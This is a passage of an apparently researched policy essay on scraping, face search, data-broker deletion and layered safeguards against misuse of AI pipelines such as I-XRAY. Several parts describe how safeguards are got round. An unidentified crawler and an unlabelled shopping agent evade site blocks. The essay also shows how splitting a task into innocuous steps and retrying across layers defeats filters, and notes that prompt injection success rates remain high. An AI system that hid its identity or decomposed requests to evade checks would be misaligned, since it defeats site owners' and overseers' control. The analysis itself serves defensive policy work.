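In August 2025 Cloudflare described an experiment on Perplexity. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed, told all bots to stay out, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages, which Cloudflare attributed partly to a crawler that did not identify itself. After Cloudflare blocked that crawler, Perplexity still answered, but it drew on other websites and gave less detail. Perplexity disputed the account, and Cloudflare sells bot-blocking services, but the result is plausible.

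A vaguer answer helps a news publisher because the reader may still have to visit its site. It helps a person named on the page less, because their name may also appear on another site that doesn't block anyone.

Blocking has not reduced overall AI bot traffic. TollBit found that the number of sites that block or redirect AI bots rose 336% in a year, while AI visits rose from one for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 to one for every 50 in the second quarter and one for every 31 by the fourth. Demand for the data grew greatly over the same period, so the ratio might have risen faster without the blocks. Nobody has a comparable set of websites without blocks to test this.

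### The scraping lawsuits

In 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ Labs, which analysed workers' public profiles for employers, to stop scraping them. hiQ sued for the right to continue. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage. It held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, probably does not cover pages that anyone can open without a password.

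Seven months after that ruling, which people often cite as if hiQ had won the case, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

Meta then sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, for breach of contract. In January 2024 a federal judge held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything from behind a login, and it dropped the case the next month. Besides slowing scrapers down, a login wall therefore gives the site a contract to enforce, and it may make the hacking law apply again.

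The current cases involve AI companies and their suppliers:

| Case | Complaint | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Anthropic's bots copied posts to train its Claude models | Returned to a California state court in March, with no decision on who is right |
| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | They took Reddit posts from Google's search results | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in July |
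| Google v. SerpApi | SerpApi got past a system that keeps bots out of search results | Dismissed for a second time in November, with 21 days to amend |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Perplexity's shopping agent operated inside customers' Amazon accounts | An appeals court lifted an injunction in August and sent the case back |

Both cases against SerpApi, which sells automated access to search results, concern SearchGuard, Google's system for telling bots from people. Reddit and Google rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access, since any human can read the pages. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the New York judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses face recognition to open only for a home's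 residents.

This helps websites, because it suggests that a page can be public for people and still legally closed to machines. But Google, which built SearchGuard, has done worse than Reddit. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that a California judge threw out Google's claims about results that contain no copyrighted content, and did not let Google rewrite them. She dismissed the rest because Google had not said enough about its licences, but let Google try again. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the second attempt also failed.

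Copyright protects photos and text but not facts such as a person's address, so a site that relies on it can defend its pictures better than its phone numbers. The person in a picture usually doesn't own the copyright and must rely on the owner to sue.

Reddit largely wants to be paid. It already licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, and the New York judge accepted lost profits from licensing as a plausible injury. A user who fears being identified gains little if the scraper becomes a customer. But Reddit also complains that scraping undermines users' ability to delete their posts, and the judge took this seriously because people on Reddit discuss subjects such as addiction and fertility. A licence can require the buyer to remove deleted posts, which a scraper has no duty to do.

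The case against Anthropic tests whether a website can use ordinary contract and property law instead. Reddit makes five such claims, and Anthropic argued that they were really about copyright and belonged in federal court. The judge rejected that argument, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. She treated unjust enrichment and unfair competition as separate from copyright. Four months later, the judge in the New York case dismissed Reddit's claims of both kinds because copyright law already covered them. The facts of the two cases differ, but websites can't yet rely on either ruling.

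Amazon's case is the most relevant to an agent that looks people up. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that because Perplexity's agent works inside a browser on the customer's own computer, the customer accesses Amazon's site and the agent is only a tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers only the hacking laws as applied to one product, and Amazon can still set rules for its own customers.

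If other courts follow the same reasoning, a people-search site couldn't use the hacking law to stop the maker of a similar agent from helping a stalker. The site could forbid agents in its terms, but it would have to detect them to enforce that ban. Perplexity had declined to label its agent in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

### Clearview against the websites

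Clearview AI, whose face database mainly serves the police, has tested these safeguards for longer than any AI lab has. After The New York Times reported on the company in January 2020, Twitter, Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo told it to stop copying their users' photos. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, replied that it had a First Amendment right to public information. None of the platforms appears to have sued.

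Clearview claimed about 3 billion images when the platforms made their demands, 10 billion in late 2021 and 30 billion in 2023. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts the figure at more than 60 billion in May 2025. If these numbers are right, about 95% of the collection was added after the demands.

A company that sells access to a database has a reason to exaggerate the database's size. Many of the later pictures may also have come from news sites and police mugshot pages, whose owners never complained. Even so, there is little sign that the letters slowed Clearview down.

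European regulators had a stronger weapon. An ordinary photo does not count as biometric data under the GDPR, but it does once software turns the face into a faceprint. Vlačihová argues that Clearview meets none of the law's conditions for doing this. Several authorities agreed that it was breaking the law:

| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
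| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

In October 2025 noyb, the group behind the PimEyes lawsuit, said that Clearview was ignoring the EU authorities, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The Greek authority could not serve its decision, according to Vlačihová, and Clearview has never appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires. An American company with no European office can ignore a European fine, but its managers may find a criminal case harder to ignore if they want to travel to Austria.

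In Britain, Clearview went to court, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, had no power to fine it because it served only foreign police and security agencies. On October 6, 2025, a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision. It held that British privacy law can apply to a foreign company whose service helps others monitor people in Britain, and that working for foreign governments doesn't exempt a private company.

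Clearview appealed again. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on October 19, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). More than four years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether the regulator had the power to issue it.

The fine may matter less to Clearview than the accompanying order to delete data. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that deletion could end its business. This is surprising because Clearview has no British customers, but it told the French regulator that it can't tell a person's nationality from a photo, so it would presumably have trouble removing only the British faces.

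American lawsuits have had mixed results. The 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union changed whom Clearview could sell to, but left the photos in place. In a separate group of lawsuits, Clearview didn't have the cash to pay everyone whose face it had copied, so the lawyers agreed on a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. This meant the people in the database would have profited if Clearview grew. A judge approved the deal in March 2025.

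A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports the court's objection that nobody representing the nationwide group had signalled agreement to such "meager" benefits. The judges also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payout, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*.

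### What remains to refuse after the copying

Deleting a photo from Facebook doesn't delete Clearview's copy of it. Websites can still refuse to supply new photos, which would make Clearview's index less useful over time. Faces age, and an index that stopped growing today would not include anyone whose first picture appears online next year. If the platforms had managed to stop Clearview from collecting their photos in February 2020, and it had found no other source, its collection would now be a twentieth of its present size.

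Regulators can give websites a reason to try harder to prevent scraping. In November 2022 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €265 million after scrapers collected the details of about 533 million Facebook users, including many phone numbers. The authority faulted the design of Facebook's contact and search tools. It could easily reach Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin.

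Authorities can also act against the customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. The fine was small next to those on Clearview itself, but a Swedish police force can't ignore a Swedish regulator. It would be much harder to act against PimEyes's customers, who are private individuals scattered around the world.

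### Taking yourself off people-search sites

Governments publish much of the information that people-search sites sell, so the sites don't need to scrape much. Property deeds, court filings and, in some states, voter lists connect a name to an address. The sites combine these with records they buy from marketing companies. Most of the sites let people opt out, but each one requires a separate request.

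In *Data Defense* (2024), Consumer Reports tested seven companies that promise to remove people's listings from people-search sites. Its researchers looked for 32 volunteers on 13 of these sites and signed most of the volunteers up with the companies. After four months, the companies had removed 117 of the 332 listings they were supposed to remove, or 35%.

The two best services did much better than that average. Optery, at $249 a year, removed 68% of the listings, and EasyOptOuts, at $20, removed 65%. The weakest services removed only 6%. For the remaining volunteers, the researchers filled in the sites' own forms by hand, and 70% of those listings disappeared. Each service had only a handful of volunteers, so small differences between them mean little, but price was clearly a poor guide to results.

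A stalker needs only one listing, so removing 70% of them can still leave a person exposed. If someone is on 13 sites and each removal independently has a 70% chance of success, the chance of getting off all 13 is 0.7<sup>13</sup>, or about 1%. Real removals aren't independent, because a person with an unusual name is easier to find and remove everywhere, but the stalker also has more than 13 sites to choose from.

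Partial removal may still defeat an automatic pipeline that checks only one site. Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote in their guide that readers who removed themselves from the sources would immediately make technology like I-XRAY ineffective. They later added a note that some people had been unable to remove themselves from the people-search site the project used.

Some companies make it harder for people to delete their data. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) says that reporters found 35 data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) whose deletion pages contained code to keep them out of Google's results. A broker earns nothing from a person it has deleted, so it has little reason to make the page easy to find.

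### One request to 650 brokers

Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker instead of filling out separate forms. Brokers had to start processing the requests on August 1.

To avoid giving brokers a new list of contact details, the system turns each phone number or email address into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. If a broker has only an old email address that the person didn't enter, the codes won't match and the record may remain. Adding more details to the request makes a match more likely.

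By early October more than 550,000 people had signed up, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of these, 99% had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. Few people would have filled in 100 forms, so this is a large improvement on opting out by hand.

But the figures don't measure how many home addresses are still for sale. The agency says brokers may keep publicly available information, such as details from a public record, so a broker could delete its data on someone's shopping habits and still show the address on their property deed. A better test would be to look up a few hundred people on the main people-search sites before and after they signed up.

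Deleted records also tend to return when a broker buys its next batch of data, so brokers must repeat the deletion every 45 days, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). A company can prevent this by keeping a suppression list, a record of people whose data it should leave out. California passed a law in September 2026 that expressly allows such lists when people ask businesses directly for deletion. From January 2027, that law will also let people demand deletion of data that a business obtained from someone else, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

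The penalties give brokers a motive to honor requests. A broker owes $200 per day for each valid request it ignores, with no cap, so ignoring 10,000 requests would cost it $2 million a day.

Enforcement has begun with easier targets. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests. The penalty for late registration is also $200 a day, so the fine equals 182 days of penalties. Pursuing unregistered brokers makes sense because DROP can't send them requests.

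### Opting out and refusing by default

The 550,000 people who had signed up by October are about 1.4% of California's population. Even if every broker complied, the other 98.6% would be no harder to find than before. Some of the people in greatest danger have presumably signed up, since a woman hiding from a violent former partner has a strong reason to. But if someone signs up only after a stalker appears next month, brokers will have been selling their data until then, and the stalker may already have their address.

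Under refusal by default, a people-search site would leave out a person's home address unless that person agreed to show it. American motor vehicle departments already do something like this. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's driver records. Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994. At first, states could release many records to anyone who asked if they let drivers opt out. In 1999 Congress began requiring the driver's consent for such releases. Courts, insurers and licensed investigators can still get records for purposes listed in the law.

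Motor vehicle departments gave up little by refusing requests for driver records, whereas people-search sites would lose most of their business if they refused. Refusal by a single source also has a limited effect, because a stalker who can't get an address from the department today can try a property deed or a people-search site. A default rule would have to cover all the easily available sources to make much difference.

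Refusal by the data sources would also hurt honest users. Reporters use people-search sites to reach witnesses and to check which of several people with the same name appears in a court file. An adopted person looking for a birth parent may have only a name and an approximate age. The law could make exceptions for these users, as it does for insurers, but a freelance reporter has no licence to show, and a long-lost cousin has no proof of the relationship.

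Websites that block crawlers cause similar losses. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, because AI companies had been getting Reddit's posts through it. Researchers who study how a community changed, or what an official deleted, lost a source as a result. The writer Masnick objects to the lawsuits for much the same reason, arguing that tolls aimed at AI companies keep everyone else out too. The 27.2% of leading sites that tell all bots to stay away also turn away researchers, who are more likely to comply than a company secretly building a face index.

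Platforms may also refuse research that is inconvenient to them. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements with the help of volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy from scraping. In the hiQ case, the Ninth Circuit worried that letting companies decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies".

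A people-search site could forward letters from people tracing relatives without revealing the address, as the US Social Security Administration did in some cases until 2014. The recipient could then decide whether to answer. This would delay a cousin by a few weeks but give a stalker no useful information. It would work less well for reporters, because a landlord under investigation could throw the letter away.

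## How should several layers share the work?

A people-search site that forwarded letters would protect someone's address but not their name. A face search engine that required a live selfie would protect the name, but only until the searcher found another engine. Each safeguard covers little by itself, so it makes sense to use several. How much that helps depends mostly on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases.

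The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this approach defence-in-depth: stacking independent safeguards so that the others still work when one fails. Its diagram shows the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together prevent many infections.

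*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces the idea to nuclear reactor safety and computer security. It quotes the American nuclear regulator's definition, under which key safety functions should be "redundant and diverse". Diversity matters as much as redundancy. The Fukushima nuclear plant had plenty of backup generators in 2011, but a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of them.

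### The arithmetic of three safeguards

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 20% of misuse. If their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of misuse gets past all three. If they fail on exactly the same cases, 20% still gets through, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Extra safeguards also refuse more honest users. If three safeguards each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate requests, independently of one another, together they refuse 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 5.9%.

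Real safeguards fall somewhere between the two extremes. Let h be the share of misuse that looks innocent to every safeguard, x the share of the remaining misuse that each one misses, and n the number of safeguards. Then

share of misuse missed = h + (1 − h)x<sup>n</sup>

If h is 15% and x is 5.9%, each safeguard misses 20% by itself, as before. But adding more of them helps much less:

| Safeguards | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 15% looks innocent to all | Missed if failures are identical | Honest requests refused, if independent |
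|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% | 20% | 5.9% |

Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. Adding the third safeguard turns away about 19,000 more honest requests. If the safeguards fail independently, it also stops about three more harmful requests, or one for every 6,000 honest requests it turns away. If instead 15% of misuse looks innocent, it stops one for every 70,000.

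I-XRAY's failures were much closer to identical than to independent, and its h was probably far above 15%. The glasses, PimEyes and the language model received different inputs, but none received the wearer's reason for looking someone up. If 95% of such lookups appear innocent to every supplier, no number of filters will stop more than 5% of them.

Layering is more promising against voice cloning fraud. A consent recording tests whether the speaker agreed, a bank's hold catches an unusual payment, and a phone call establishes that the daughter is at work. Downloading a model lets a gang avoid the consent check but doesn't help it get past the phone call. These safeguards aren't fully independent either, since a parent who is frightened enough to argue with the bank may be too frightened to ring their daughter. But an estimate that assumes independence would be much less misleading here than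 for I-XRAY.

AI developers mostly combine several safeguards within their own companies. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices: filtering the training data, training the finished model, monitoring use, controlling access and testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content monitor, which may all check the same conversation. It also notes that people can sometimes get harmful results by splitting a task into innocuous steps. A pipeline already splits tasks into steps by design.

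### Trying again

The 0.8% applies to one attempt. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 55% chance of getting through at least once. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts how often attackers succeed within ten attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read). The success rates developers report have fallen over time but remain fairly high.

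A pipeline makes repeated attempts easier because the misuser can keep the output of every step that worked. Suppose a misuser needs about five attempts on average to get past each of three safeguards. If a request had to pass all three at once, the misuser would need about 125 attempts on average. If each safeguard protects a separate step, the misuser needs only about 15 in all. For example, after a people-search site refuses a request, the user still has the list of links from a face search and can take it to another site the next day.

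Closing an account after a few refusals would make further attempts harder. This works better when the company that closes the account can tell the companies at other layers, but sharing that information is also the most contentious way for layers to cooperate.

### How responsibility gets lost

Building several safeguards usually takes several companies, and each may expect another to do it. Widder and Nafus looked for the source of this attitude in interviews with AI engineers on four continents, including four university researchers, seven open-source contributors and employees of eight companies.

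The engineers at the top of the chain, who made general tools, thought the possible uses were endless and so treated harm as a general problem with AI. In the middle, a man who had assembled a translation system from existing components did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, and he thought the client who deployed the system was responsible for any biased translations. At the bottom, the lead engineer at a virtual reality company with military customers was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

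Engineers therefore passed responsibility in both directions, and even the people closest to the users didn't take it on. Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also makes ignorance of the other parts seem like good engineering, so the engineers weren't necessarily making excuses. Growth adds to the problem. One participant knew all of his project's clients but expected to lose track if there were 10,000.

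The sample is small, and the researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and the largest developers now employ teams to deal with misuse. Still, Meta and PimEyes responded to I-XRAY in much the same way two years later. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of research on AI accountability, lists gaps between organisations as one of its 20 themes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points to poor record-keeping across the chain, which lets each participant plausibly blame another.

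One of the engineers was on a team that made face detection software, which finds faces in a picture without identifying them. The team removed parts of the toolkit that would have made it too easy to turn this into face recognition, a misuse he could foresee. He admitted that anyone could still train their own model. In terms of the earlier cost formula, the team made one step harder without stopping anyone determined, and it didn't have to know who its users were.

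Widder and Nafus suggest that companies ask more of each other, for example through contracts or through documents about a model's flaws that each company adds to before passing the model on. This could help a hospital that buys diagnostic software, but it would have done little about I-XRAY, whose builders already understood the risks better than any supplier did.

### Testing the joins

If each company tests only its own component, nobody tests what the components do together. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh propose auditing the "cascade", meaning how each component's effects pass to the next and build up.

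In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each component has done roughly what its maker intended, but together they have opened a workplace mental health case for someone who had a bad afternoon.

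An audit of the language model would miss this because the model responded properly to its input. An audit of the whole chatbot might catch the unnecessary report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to track data as it moves between components, and to examine which company controls each component and what that company can see. They expect agents to make such audits harder, since an agent may choose different components each time it runs.

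The proposal sets out directions for research and has not been tried. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that publishing how the safeguards fit together may help people get around them. The proposal also suits a chatbot with a corporate owner better than a private pipeline, where only the misuser could let an auditor in.

However, instead of finding a stalker's pipeline, auditors could build a likely one from products on sale, run it on volunteers and record what each supplier could have noticed. Nguyen and Ardayfio did roughly the first part of this, except that many of their subjects were strangers. In a proper version, auditors would also tell the suppliers that a test was coming, but not when, and count how many noticed it.

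### Europe divides the duty by role

The EU AI Act gives different duties to companies that provide AI and those that use it. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Many of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those for identifying people remotely from their faces. If someone ran I-XRAY in Europe, the division might look like this:

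| Role | Main duties | Who that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it and, if it is among the most capable, reduce serious risks | The language model's developer |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage the system's risks, test it and keep records | Probably PimEyes, and possibly the students |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system | Possibly nobody |

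"Possibly nobody" is there because the legal definition of a deployer, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That exemption is sensible for someone planning a holiday with a chatbot, but it also covers a stalker who acts alone, although other laws still apply to the stalker.

The students might count as providers under a rule about changes of purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider then no longer has a provider's duties but must cooperate and supply information. This rule puts the duty on whoever knows the purpose, much as the end-to-end argument would, and it has the same weakness when that person is the one misusing the system.

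The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply, according to the text published by activeMind.legal. Many open-source components are exempt. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the roles more finely, separating companies that retrain a model from those that build it into a product.

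I-XRAY's suppliers had no such agreement with each other, and the students had agreed only to the standard customer terms. A written agreement is useful when a camera company hires a face recognition company, but it is hard to imagine one between a face search engine and every website where a customer might then look up someone's address.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed many of them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside other products. The ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping is already in force. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed during the negotiations to extend the duty to cooperate to general-purpose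 model providers and to penalise breaches.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Europe's revised Product Liability Directive also makes manufacturers of defective components and software strictly liable, which means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. This could make suppliers more careful about faults. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, which would be hard for a woman whose stalker found her with a face search engine that worked as designed.

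### Guidance and case law in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. NIST advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure how much the model would help them, protect it from theft, delay its release until the safeguards match the risk, and keep looking for misuse afterward. The revision added suggestions for other companies in the chain, such as those that host models or build applications on them.

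The guidance is voluntary, and its most detailed advice concerns biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. That focus is reasonable because a developer can test whether a model gives better advice on making a toxin than a search engine does. A similar test for I-XRAY would measure how well the model finds a name in a web page, which any useful model would do well.

American courts have mostly dealt with suppliers of general tools in copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to copy programmes. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable, because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In a 2005 case against the file-sharing company Grokster, the Court held that a company could still be liable if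 it encouraged people to infringe.

Like an ordinary camera maker, Sony had no control over its recorders after selling them. Cox Communications, an internet provider, was more like a hosted service. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts that music companies, including Sony, relied on more than 163,000 notices of infringement by Cox's customers. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off people who didn't pay. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

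On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a provider must intend the infringement to be liable for contributory infringement, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says a plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

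Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes the ruling for placing liability on those most responsible for the harm. The case for this is good with internet access, since disconnecting a household over one teenager's downloads also cuts off everyone else in it. Closing a face search account, by contrast, usually affects one person. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), wanted to leave room for other forms of secondary liability.

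*Cox* is a copyright case, so it doesn't settle what a face search engine owes to the people in its index. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the ruling may have implications for generative AI services. The Court had also taken a narrow view of suppliers' liability in a 2023 terrorism case, ruling that Twitter had not aided an attack merely by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts.

If courts applied the same reasoning to identification, PimEyes could point to customers who search for their own faces, and its knowledge that others search for other people would count for little. An app sold as a way to identify strangers would face more legal risk. Such a rule gives companies a reason to advertise carefully but little reason to read complaints. Liability wouldn't depend on whether a company can see a user's purpose and has the means to act, which are two of the conditions for refusing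 well, and companies would lose a motive to refuse.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They would still hold the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Under these criteria, the camera maker would bear little responsibility for I-XRAY, the language model's developer somewhat more and PimEyes a good deal more. The criteria are fairer than a test of intent alone but much less predictable, so a small company might spend more on lawyers than on safeguards.

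### Passing on a warning

A warning from one company can give another some of the context it lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that data and cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms each have different opportunities to notice risks, but share little of what they learn. The report mentions one channel for sharing, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but its members are mainly large AI developers, so a warning there would not reach a people-search site.

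Companies have gone furthest in sharing the work of fighting child sexual abuse material. An essay on AI risk management published by the Knight First Amendment Institute cites this work as a model because shared infrastructure lowers each company's costs and brings in outside organisations. In Lantern, a programme that began in 2023, technology companies exchange signals about accounts that break their child safety rules. During a trial, the file storage company Mega passed on links it had removed, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages.

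Sharing could lead all face search engines to refuse when one does. At the invented prices given earlier, this would add $370 to the misuser's costs instead of $15.

Companies in different layers could also combine evidence that is weak by itself. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who use both a face search engine and a people-search site are harassing strangers. Suppose these harassers are 50 times as likely as other customers to search for a dozen faces in an evening, and 50 times as likely to look up a dozen addresses. Either pattern alone raises the probability of harassment to about 0.5%. Both together raise it to about 20% if the patterns are otherwise unrelated. The true figure would probably be lower, because a private investigator would also show both patterns, but it could still be high enough to justify a closer look.

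But the two companies have to establish that they share a customer before they can combine their evidence. The combined record would show whose face someone searched for and whose address they looked up afterwards. That would reveal a reporter's sources, or that a woman was trying to find out whether her violent former husband had moved nearby. Hashing the customers' email addresses would hide them from outsiders, but both companies already hold the addresses and could recognise the match. Someone planning misuse could also open each account with a different email address to avoid a match, which would push companies towards demanding identity documents.

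Sharing warnings would also make mistakes more damaging. Suppose ten companies each wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 honest customers, independently. Someone who uses all ten has about a 1% chance of being flagged by at least one. A customer flagged this way would nearly always lose only one account if the companies didn't share warnings, but would lose all ten if every company acted on every warning. They might also never learn which company made the mistake.

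Rivals who agree on whom to refuse can also harm competition. Group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, can violate American antitrust law. A large company might report a competitor's product as abuse. Amazon already objects to Perplexity's shopping agent, and a shared warning could have led other shops to block it before a court considered the dispute. When Facebook closed the New York University researchers' accounts, the harm to them would have been much worse if other platforms had done the same.

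Warnings about patterns avoid most of these problems. PimEyes could tell people-search sites that accounts like the students' tend to look up many unrelated names within minutes, without naming anyone. Each site could then search its own records and decide what to do. Pattern warnings are less effective than sharing names, and misusers may learn what to avoid if a warning leaks. For named accounts, a reasonable compromise is to share only confirmed cases of serious harm, give each warning an expiry date, require the receiving company to check for itself, and let the customer appeal.

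### Should governance start with the model?

Much of AI policy still starts with the foundation model. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in regulation, most of which concern developers: access to their models for testing, independent checks on their safety claims, evidence before release, and a power to stop them.

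There are good arguments for placing safeguards at the model layer. A few companies make the most capable models, while many thousands build applications, so a regulator can inspect the model developers far more easily. A safeguard in a widely used model also applies to every product built on it, including products from companies too small to employ a safety team. The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, so any check for dangerous abilities has to happen beforehand. These arguments are strongest when a single answer could help someone kill many people.

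The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues, by contrast, that constraining models can block useful applications and hold back research and competition while preventing little harm. It adds that developers often lack the expertise to judge harm in a school or a hospital. More broadly, it argues that making each component less hazardous may not make anyone safer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system because the levees had failed, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

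The essay recommends starting with the harm and mapping the organisations and components that contribute to it. If a stalker has arrived at a woman's door, someone who asks how he got her address will come to the people-search site much sooner than someone who starts with I-XRAY's language model and asks what it should refuse to read.

The essay aims to structure the debate rather than settle it, and both sides can be right about different harms. A developer can recognise a request for help with a toxin from the request itself, so it makes sense to regulate the model. Controls on the model add little protection against looking up strangers if the model receives only scraps of text, but they add more when a developer sells an agent that does the whole lookup.
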